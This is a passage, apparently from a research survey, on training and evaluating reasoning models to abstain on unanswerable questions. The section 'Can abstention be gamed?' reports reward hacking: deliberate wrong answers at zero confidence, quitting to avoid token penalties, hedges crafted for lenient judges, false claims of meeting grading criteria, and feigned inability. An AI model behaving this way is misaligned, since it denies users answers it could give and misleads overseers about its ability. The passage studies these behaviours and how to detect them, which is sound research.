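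Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They recruited 126 participants and analyzed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged whether each of six questions was answerable, then typed an answer or explained what was missing. The questions were grade-school math problems, some with a value removed, and common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Participants recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, and there was no clear difference in how long they spent on answerable and unanswerable ones.

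Reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than the participants. Their chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although the prompt told them to stop as soon as they found information missing. The participants also had some help, since they first saw an example of each kind of question and had to choose between two buttons.

A language model then searched the chains for the first sentence that mentioned missing information, which usually came within about the first quarter of the chain. Such a mention doesn't always mean that the reasoning model had reached a decision, because the search also counted sentences that proposed an assumption to fill the gap. Even so, much of the remaining reasoning was probably unnecessary.

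*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* offers further evidence that models can recognize a problem as unanswerable and still fail to abstain. The researchers gave five reasoning models 1,000 of the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. The weakest model declined 18% of them, invented an answer to 29%, and ran out of tokens on 53%. For the strongest, the figures were 52%, 17% and 31%.

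They also interrupted the failed chains at several points and asked for an answer. Of the chains that would have run out of tokens, 53% to 85%, depending on the model, produced a correct abstention at least once. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models usually gave a correct explanation, but this second test is less convincing because the prompt revealed that something was wrong with the question. A probe trained to tell answerable from unanswerable questions avoids this problem. It became more accurate as the reasoning continued, exceeding 80% by the end for most models.

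### Paying for shorter reasoning

A simple way to train a model to stop sooner is to subtract a little reward for every token. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by giving 1 point for a right answer or a justified abstention and subtracting 0.0001 points per token beyond the first 200 (512 for their largest model). A successful 4,096-token response still earned about 0.6 points, more than any failure.

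In GRPO, however, even a tiny length penalty can dominate some updates. Suppose two responses to a question both fail, one after 1,000 tokens and the other after 3,000, and receive rewards of −0.08 and −0.28. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The penalty trains the model to fail quickly on questions it never gets right. If the question has an answer, "I don't know" also counts as a failure, so the model may learn to guess sooner.

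Their alternative, SURE, penalizes only the reasoning that follows the first mention of missing information. If the chain has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention a gap, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. If no sentence mentions a gap, the last term is zero. The table applies the formula to an unanswerable question.

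| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 25 and abstains after sentence 30 | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 25 and abstains after sentence 100 | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap and invents an answer | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 25 and invents an answer after sentence 100 | 0.13 |

A correct response always earns more than an incorrect one. But among incorrect responses, a model earns more by never mentioning the gap than by mentioning it and carrying on. It could also earn more by delaying the first mention. In training, however, the 4-billion-parameter models mentioned gaps at about the same point as before and wrote less afterwards, while the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned them sooner.

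The next table compares the rewards. Token counts are averages for four models. The last two columns cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises.

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | 69% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | 85% | 69% |
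| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | 77% | 72% |

SURE made chains on unanswerable questions about half as long without reducing the share of right answers. But the models declined fewer unanswerable questions than with either of the simpler rewards. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore seems to come from rewarding abstention, and the efficiency term mainly saves tokens. The length penalty saved far more tokens, but reduced right answers by 8 per 100 answerable questions.

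The amount of training also mattered. On grade-school problems, Phi-4-mini got 92% of the answerable questions right and declined 74% of the unanswerable ones after 100 steps of SURE training. After 200 steps, the figures were 73% and 79%. For Qwen3-4B, both figures were lower after 200 steps than after 20. A developer who tracked only the average reward could miss that a model was getting better at declining unanswerable questions but worse at answering the others.

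When told that a task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the models trained with SURE added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, and those trained with the length penalty added 103. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that SURE leaves reasoning more flexible. The evidence is mixed, because the length-penalized chains were much shorter to begin with. On answerable questions, the length-penalized chains grew by about a third and the SURE chains by about a fifth.

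### Judging the question first

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Judge-Then-Solve, a method that trains a model to begin its reasoning chain by committing to a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop thinking and abstain. Otherwise it goes on to solve the problem.

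Training began with 1,091 examples of this format and continued with GRPO. The reward has separate terms for following the format, acting in line with the verdict, and getting the right result. For the result, a right answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a needless abstention loses 1. A length term, worth at most 0.1 points in either direction, applies only to failures. It favors shorter chains when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it should have found an answer, so it doesn't push the model to shorten its reasoning on solvable problems.

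| Model and method | Gap noticed | Declined | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 45% | 19% | 2,606 | 92% |
| – told to check for missing information | 57% | 53% | 715 | 89% |
| – ordinary GRPO with unanswerable questions | 65% | 53% | 1,765 | 90% |
| – Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 349 | 87% |
| Qwen3 30B | 53% | 21% | 2,839 | 98% |
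| – told to check for missing information | 73% | 66% | 960 | 94% |
| – ordinary GRPO with unanswerable questions | 69% | 64% | 1,200 | 96% |
| – Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 343 | 93% |

After this training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap, partly because the format makes writing the verdict and abstaining almost the same act. Training didn't help Qwen3 notice more gaps than prompting did, and it still missed about 27% of them. Judging first may also be hard when a gap appears only several steps into a solution.

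The models declined 5% to 8% of the answerable questions, which matters if most questions are answerable. If 5 in every 100 questions lacked information, Qwen3 trained with Judge-Then-Solve would decline about 0.4 more of those 5 than with ordinary GRPO, but would answer about 2.6 fewer of the other 95 correctly. The DeepSeek model would decline 1.8 more and answer 3.3 fewer correctly. The method therefore makes most sense where missing information is common or wrong answers are very harmful. Gu and colleagues have medical advice in mind, where patients often leave out symptoms or test results.

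### Stopping without retraining the model

When the probe in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* indicates that a question is probably unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction not to make unstated assumptions and to write "I don't know" if information is missing. It then ends the chain of thought. The method raised abstention on unanswerable competition problems from 17% to 61% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 2 percentage points.

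When the researchers cut Qwen3-8B's chains short without the instruction, the share of unanswerable problems with invented answers rose from 17% to 30%. With both the cut and the instruction, it fell to 12%. A model that is forced to finish suddenly tends to supply an answer, so a system that stops hopeless reasoning also has to tell the model to abstain or write the abstention itself.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probe with SURE on Qwen3-4B. SURE correctly declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, and the probe declined 79%. SURE also needlessly declined fewer of the answerable questions, 18% compared with 33% for the probe. The prompt already told the model to stop when it found a gap, and the model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions without either method, so the probe had little room to improve the result.

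In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use only the text of the reasoning chain to decide when to stop it. They compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that distinguish reasoning about unanswerable problems, and they count how often these occur. One version of the method stops the chain when the phrases arrive significantly faster than they do in reasoning about answerable problems. Another stops it when the number of phrases per token so far exceeds a cutoff.

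The developer sets the cutoff using chains about answerable problems, and needs no examples of unanswerable questions for this step. Suppose the developer has 99 of these chains and accepts stopping 5% of such chains by mistake. The developer records the highest density each chain reached at any check and uses the 95th-smallest of the 99 values as the cutoff. If a new answerable problem comes from the same source, its chain's highest density is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the cutoff is at most 5%.

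Across 12 models and four sets of math problems, the density rule stopped 49% to 75% of the chains on unanswerable problems and 3% to 6% of those on answerable ones. It saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on the unanswerable problems. A cutoff on length alone stopped only 9% to 62% of the chains on unanswerable problems, and on one test set it also stopped 21% of those on answerable ones. Length is a poor guide because an answerable problem may also be long.

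Xie and colleagues also compared their rule with the probe from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They set both cutoffs using grade-school problems, then tested them on other problem sets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Test set | Probe: answerable stopped | Probe: unanswerable stopped | Phrase density: answerable stopped | Phrase density: unanswerable stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
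| GSM-MC | 6% | 88% | 4% | 88% |
| UMWP | 3% | 68% | 7% | 69% |
| MiP | 40% | 94% | 6% | 83% |
| MMLU math | 41% | 95% | 6% | 86% |

On the two sets least like the grade-school problems, the probe stopped about 40% of the chains it should have let continue. Davidov's probe transferred well between easy and hard problems, but it predicts something different, and that test measured accuracy at a given abstention rate. A probe can still rank chains well on new questions even if the right cutoff changes.

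The rule relies on phrases that express doubt, so it would miss a model that detects a gap without writing about it. It might also miss a model that solves more of the problem without visible reasoning. The rule runs only every 250 tokens, so it also misses reasoning chains that end before the first check.

### Two reasons to stop

Unanswerable questions need different rules from questions the model probably won't answer correctly. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and *s* the probability that the model would answer correctly if an answer exists. The overall chance of a right answer is (1 − *u*)*s*. If *u* is 90% and *s* is 80%, this is 8%. It is also 8% if the question certainly has an answer but *s* is 8%. A rule based on the overall chance would treat these cases alike, although they need different remedies.

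Once a model has confirmed that a necessary fact is missing, it should stop and say what is missing, however much budget remains. If the problem is answerable but the model's chance of solving it is low, that chance may still rise, so the model has to weigh the value of further thinking before it gives up.

Davidov and colleagues address problems that are answerable but too hard for the model. The methods for missing information do not, and some discourage giving up on such problems. Gu and colleagues deduct a point whenever a model abstains on an answerable question, even one it has no realistic chance of solving. Xie and colleagues count stopping on an answerable question as an error even if the model would have got it wrong. A model could therefore learn to recognize missing premises perfectly and still use its whole budget on an olympiad problem far beyond its ability.

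A third kind of rule applies when the model already has the right answer and keeps checking it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, describe a reasoning chain that reached the right answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452. The model should stop and answer in such cases, so a signal that more thinking is useless isn't by itself a reason to abstain.

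### Long chains and agents

Most of these experiments used short tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens in training and 10,000 in testing, and Gu and colleagues trained Judge-Then-Solve with at most 8,192. The longest chains came from a side experiment with ordinary GRPO. After training on problems with missing premises, Qwen3's average response to hard but answerable math problems fell from 44,000 tokens to 34,800. The share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts hardly changed, from 86.4% to 86.9%. This suggests that such training can shorten long reasoning too, although the experiment didn't test whether the model gives up on problems it can't solve.

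*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest equivalent to Davidov's rule for agents, which work through many rounds of actions and results. Ruan, Huang and colleagues found that simple probes could predict from the first round whether an agent would eventually fail. Their system checks the agent after each of several early rounds and sets the cutoffs together so that a chosen share of successful runs survives all the checks. If three checks each let 97% of the remaining successful runs through, about 91% survive. With a target of 90%, the system saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check, but that target allows it to abandon one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

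*BAGEN* (2026) uses the model's own forecasts instead of a probe, and ends a run when the model predicts it can't finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 40% of runs fail and all runs are equally long, the saving is 11% to 26% of all tokens. GPT-5.2 saved the most but had the highest rate of wrongly abandoned runs, at 6.6%. On a search task with short runs, the savings were close to zero because the runs usually ended before the model predicted failure.

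*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often recognized that a search result was useless but rarely stopped because of it. The agents answered questions by searching ten paragraphs, with a budget of eight actions, and the researchers deliberately made some searches fail. Continuing could be reasonable if an agent doesn't know its budget or how unanswered questions are scored, so the researchers also tested prompts that stated both.

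A model can give up on one attempt without abstaining on the task, and the abandoned run may still contain useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a monitor to predict failure at each step of a programming task, then extracts partial progress from the abandoned run and gives it to a fresh attempt.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. Unlike a model that abandons a chain of thought, an agent may already have altered files or sent a message. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore distinguishes tasks that an agent should decline before it acts from those that become infeasible or harmful partway through. It also separates tasks that only produce information from those with irreversible effects. When the effects are irreversible, the value of stopping depends on what the agent has already done, which a fixed abstention reward does not account for.

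## Can abstention be gamed?

A model should earn credit for declining, or for stating low confidence, only when it would probably have been wrong. But rewards and benchmark scores depend only on the response, so training can also favor a model that fails, quits or hedges on questions it could have answered.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study one form of gaming, which they call confidence reward hacking. A model gives a wrong answer with low stated confidence because the scoring rule rewards that more than an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues got an extreme case when they trained on the Brier score alone and the model gave empty answers at 0% confidence. This doesn't require intent, since training makes any response that scores well more likely.

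### Deliberate errors

RLCR's reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score. Suppose a developer who wants better calibration subtracts the Brier score twice. A model that has a 30% chance of being right, and honestly states 30%, then scores 0.02 if it is right and −0.18 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.12. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

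With a weight of *k* on the Brier score, an honest attempt earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, Brier score subtracted once | Honest attempt, subtracted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 |

At double weight, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Below 25%, a small increase in that probability lowers the expected reward of an honest attempt.

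Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this. Let *f*(*r*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *r*, and *g*(*r*) the reward for a wrong one. A reward can't be hacked in this way if it meets three conditions:

- *r f*′(*r*) + (1 − *r*) *g*′(*r*) = 0 at every *r*, so that a model reporting its true probability gains nothing from a small change in the report.
- As *r* rises, *f* never falls and *g* never rises.
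- As *r* approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right at the rate *f*(*r*) − *g*(*r*), the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence *r*. This gap never shrinks as *r* rises, so if it is at least zero at zero confidence, it is at least zero everywhere. With a weight of *k* on the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so *k* must be at most 1. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward also meets the conditions, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

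Any weighted average of Chow's rule over many users' thresholds, like the one Wu's group used, is a reward that meets the conditions. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets the conditions is such an average, apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. At zero confidence no user relies on the answer, so right and wrong answers receive the same reward.

A logarithmic score can favor a deliberate error over an honest attempt. If a right answer stated with confidence *r* earns 1 + ln *r* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *r*), a right answer at very low confidence loses many points, and an honest attempt beats a deliberate error only when the model's chance of being right is above about 65%. Tan and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the logarithms by about 0.19 and setting a minimum stated confidence of about 0.5%.

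### Hacked rewards in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, with their built-in reasoning modes off, on HotpotQA questions after removing two paragraphs from each. Easy questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both. The graders counted an abstention as a wrong answer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results as easy / medium / hard.

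| Training reward | Hackable? | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54% / 29% / 11% | 1% / 12% / 27% |
| Correctness only | No | 67% / 43% / 21% | 0% / 2% / 6% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | No | 66% / 40% / 19% | 1% / 12% / 25% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Yes | 65% / 32% / 14% | 3% / 32% / 53% |
| Correctness plus log score | Yes | 63% / 26% / 11% | 7% / 45% / 66% |
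| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | No | 66% / 43% / 21% | 0% / 3% / 9% |
| Brier score alone | Yes | 3% / 0% / 0% | 93% / 95% / 95% |

The model's failures were mostly abstentions, and mostly on harder questions. Subtracting the Brier score once barely changed abstentions from their level before training, while subtracting it twice roughly doubled them on hard questions. In a batch from the end of Qwen2.5-3B's training with the score subtracted twice, six of eight responses to one question were "Unknown" or similar at 0% confidence. The other two gave a definite answer at 60% and 70% confidence, so the model didn't abstain consistently.

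A developer could easily miss this loss, because Qwen3-4B trained with the doubled Brier score was still more accurate at every level of difficulty than before training. The loss shows only in comparison with a model trained for correctness alone, which got 11 more medium questions right per 100.

The usual calibration measures can be better for the hacked model. Gemma 4 E2B had a better Brier score (0.12 vs. 0.21) and ranking score (0.90 vs. 0.73) when trained with the doubled score than with the single score, but it got 30% of the questions right instead of 42%. RLCR's formula, accuracy minus the Brier score, correctly ranks the single-score model higher (0.21 vs. 0.17), so evaluators should report it alongside calibration.

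Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking. Damani and colleagues saw hacking with a log score in a toy prediction task but not on HotpotQA, and they suspect it depends on the data and the size of the model. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Gemma did not hack the log reward, and Qwen3-4B hacked neither reward on DeepMath, a set of hard math problems. Qwen2.5-3B ended with almost no right answers on DeepMath under both rewards. Even when they trained it for correctness alone, it got only 39% to 53% right, depending on difficulty, which is close to or below the break-even points of 50% and 65%. On an easier math set, where it got most problems right, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm. This resembles abstention collapse, which also depends on whether attempts earn enough reward on average.

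Low stated confidence doesn't prove hacking either. In some runs that Tan and colleagues discarded, Qwen2.5-3B gave a confidence of 10 out of 100 while writing that its answer came directly from a source. It was probably treating 10 as the maximum.

A reward that meets the conditions can still lower accuracy. One such reward averages ternary rewards over evenly spread thresholds, giving *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-3B got 23% to 33% of DeepMath problems right with this reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favor low-confidence responses early in training. These responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

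Developers sometimes want a model to answer "Unknown", for example when both paragraphs are missing. Tan and colleagues propose encouraging this below a chosen probability *t* by subtracting constants from the two rewards. With RLCR's reward, an honest attempt then earns (*p* − *t*)² points on average, and a zero-confidence failure earns *t*². Failing is better until *p* reaches 2*t*, so if a developer set *t* to 40%, the model should decline whenever *p* is below 80%. A simpler method would be to give an explicit "I don't know" its own reward of *t*². An honest answer earns *p*² on average under RLCR's original reward, so answering would be better exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. However, abstention would again be a choice during training, with the risk of collapse that Che and colleagues identified.

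### Quitting to save tokens

A penalty on tokens can teach a model to decline before it has tried. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining scores 0. Suppose also that thinking would give the model a 60% chance of being right, but no way to tell whether it had succeeded. Answering would then earn 0.2 points on average, before the token penalty. If the penalty for that thinking is 0.25 points, the model does better to decline at once.

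Declining is the right decision if the 0.25-point penalty reflects something that matters outside training, such as money or a user's time. But developers often penalize length only to stop models from rambling. In that case, the model learns to decline questions that its users would want it to attempt.

If the model loses *C* points for thinking, an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above (*L* + *C*)/(1 + *L*). The table uses *L* = 1 and a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, as in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, but without their allowance of unpenalized tokens.

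| Tokens needed | Cost in points | Probability needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 2,500 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% |

The distortion is largest on long problems and smaller when the model can detect whether it has solved the problem. If the model in the example could do this, it would answer only after solving the problem, and thinking would be worth 0.6 points instead of 0.2.

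The clearest sign of such quitting comes from Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles. The model often cited time or effort when it declined a puzzle, and retries solved most of those puzzles. Other experiments show a related problem in models that earned nothing for abstaining. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that when the length penalty was too high, answers became too short for the model to solve the problem, and accuracy collapsed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) found that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often made models worse.

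One remedy is to penalize length only in right answers. In the example, the probability needed to start then falls from 62.5% to about 57%, still above the intended 50%. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that does this and can also switch the penalty off when accuracy drops.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead scales the length penalty on right answers by a power of the model's success rate, so the penalty is smaller on harder problems. Wrong answers get a fixed penalty if they come close to the length limit. On a problem the model never solves, responses may therefore differ only in length, and training can still favor the shorter wrong answer. A model could also game SURE's penalty by delaying its first mention of missing information.

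A developer can also state in the prompt how much each token reduces the reward, and vary that amount during training. If the model still declines when the stated amount is zero, and then solves many of the same problems when made to continue, it has learned to act as if tokens always reduce the reward. This test needs problems with known answers. Varying the amount may not work, since the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on many stated penalties largely ignored them.

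### High accuracy on very few answers

A model can raise its selective accuracy by answering almost nothing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of the answer. The share of responses with a definite answer fell from 90% to 11% and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, but selective accuracy rose from 56% to 66%.

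That increase is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test the model got just one of five right. The model also may not have learned to avoid committing to an answer. The reward favored responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and the answer came last, so the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk propose a reward that depends on whether the model gives a definite answer, or on whether that answer is correct.

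A low hallucination rate can be misleading, but it can also reflect real improvement. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma only about 3%. Llama's abstentions avoided wrong answers without losing any right ones overall. On the same benchmark, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions or more. We can't tell from their hallucination rates alone how many of those they could have answered.

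Artificial Analysis calculated that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 in the original ranking for its factual test. That placement is fair when a wrong answer loses 1 point, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. No tested model exploited this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score far above zero.

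A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on a test where every question calls for abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a 100-question test of this kind, alongside a mixed set of 50 questions. On the mixed set, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined 10% of the answerable questions when instructed to abstain if they lacked evidence.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests more directly whether abstention depends on the question. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced each right answer with another wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. High abstention rates therefore mostly reflected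 a general tendency to decline. Some of those abstentions may still have been justified, because a model may not know the right answer even when it is listed.

Reporting accuracy at high coverage prevents a model from scoring well by answering only a few easy questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage, as well as the area under the whole risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that an error rate at one coverage level describes performance only at that level and counts only accepted answers.

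*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. This biases the measure, because the error rate on the few most confident answers counts as much as the error rate on nearly all of them. If a model gives ten answers and only the most confident one is wrong, the average is 29%. If only the fifth most confident is wrong, the average is 8%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a corrected measure that weights the error rate at each level of coverage by that coverage. In this example, the corrected measure counts the error as a share of all ten answers at every level, which gives 10% and 6%, a much smaller difference.

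A full curve also exposes the hacked Gemma model, which is wrong 70% of the time at full coverage, compared with 58% for the model trained on the single Brier score. But a curve requires an answer and a confidence for every question, and a model that writes "I don't know" provides only one point. Evaluators can get more points by repeating the test with different stated penalties. This also reveals models that ignore the penalty, because they give about the same point each time.

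Developers can penalize needless abstention during training, but they have to decide which abstentions are needless. Zhai and colleagues penalize every abstention on an answerable question, which encourages guessing. Zhang and colleagues lower the reward for declining toward −1 when the model declines far more questions than expected, and raise it toward 1 when the model declines far fewer. The expected rate comes from an earlier model's success rates, so it becomes outdated as the model learns.

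Estimating the success rate *p* from current attempts creates a different problem, because a deliberate error lowers the estimate and so raises the reward for abstaining. With the reward of 1 − 2*p* that Pan and colleagues propose for abstaining, a group of 16 with one deliberate error and 15 abstentions would average 0.88 points per response, while 16 honest attempts at a question with a 60% success rate would average 0.2. An algorithm that optimized the whole group's reward would encourage the deliberate error, but GRPO doesn't, because it doesn't credit a response for raising the rewards of others.

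### Hedges that a judge credits

A hedged answer can earn credit from a lenient judge whether or not the question is answerable. Suppose half the questions in a test are unanswerable, and a model always gives its best guess with a warning that information may be missing. If the judge credits right guesses on the answerable half and warnings on the other half, and the model guesses right 60% of the time on the answerable half, it scores 80% without distinguishing between the two kinds of question.

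*MARO* (2026) found this type of response in a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. When the documents didn't contain the answer, one version usually noted the missing evidence and then supplied a nearby figure. A reader could mistake another year's value for the right one. Adding a guard turned some hedges into clean refusals, but also made the system refuse some questions it should have answered.

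Judges can also reward things unrelated to the answer. In *MARO*, identical answers received different scores when the judge saw different records of the system's intermediate work. The paper recommends also grading the answer without those records.

Reinforcement learning can make gaming worse, because a model learns to do whatever the judge rewards. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its responses met the grading criteria even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these responses high scores. Regrading with an instruction to ignore such claims and quote supporting text lowered the scores. But the researchers selected responses for regrading by matching keywords and phrases, so they could miss claims worded differently.

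Evasive answers can be harder to detect than false claims. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses constructed examples that replace the answer with impressive jargon, such as "the option matching the relevant diagnostic pattern". These examples show what kind of answer a judge must catch, but not how often training produces it. Using more judges doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but training still collapsed in the same way as with one model.

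Hedges are useful only if a model attaches them mainly to answers that are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models do this without prompting. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave a ranking score of 0.56, barely better than chance. When a question left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the attempted answers noted the gap or stated an assumption first.

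These models hedged only weakly and didn't add caveats to every answer, and the experiment didn't reward them for hedging. A model that added the same caveat to every answer would get a ranking score of exactly 0.5. A judge that looked at one response at a time and rewarded caveats would miss this, so evaluators need to compare the caveats on right and wrong answers.

Evaluators can also require a separate field containing either a definite answer or "I don't know", and ask for a numerical confidence. A best guess with a warning then can't count as both an answer and an abstention. But this format loses useful detail, such as which fact is missing, unless there is another field for it. A model can also meet the confidence requirement by giving the same number every time.

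### Feigned inability

A model might also decline or get wrong a question it could answer correctly. "I don't know" looks the same whether the model lacks the answer, has learned to decline too often, or is withholding the answer.

Forcing an answer can distinguish some of these cases. When forced, Che and colleagues' collapsed models could still correctly answer easy questions they had declined. But the test can't show why a model declined, because a shared tendency to abstain, a token penalty and a strategy of hiding ability could all produce the same gap between what a model answers when allowed to abstain and what it can answer.

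A wrong forced answer is much less informative than a correct one. The model may not know the answer, or the incentive that made it abstain may also make it answer incorrectly when forced. Forced accuracy is therefore a lower limit on ability, apart from lucky guesses. Multiple-choice tests can sometimes reveal hidden knowledge. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, so a model that gets only five right is probably using some knowledge to avoid the right answers, though a model that gets 25 right could also be hiding what it knows.

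When an evaluator forces a reasoning model to answer a question it declined, the result also depends on how much thinking the model is allowed first. If it must answer immediately, it may fail a problem that it could solve in 10,000 tokens. If it is allowed those tokens and answers correctly, it may still have been right to decline under its original budget.

Evaluators can also test the model on questions it could solve before training, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with problems that the original model had got right in all eight attempts. The original model answered before the penalty was introduced, so the penalty gave it no reason to fail. If the trained model now gets such a problem wrong, it may be hiding its ability, or training may have damaged that ability. The check also can't detect a model withholding abilities it gained during training, because the original model's answers don't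 show them.
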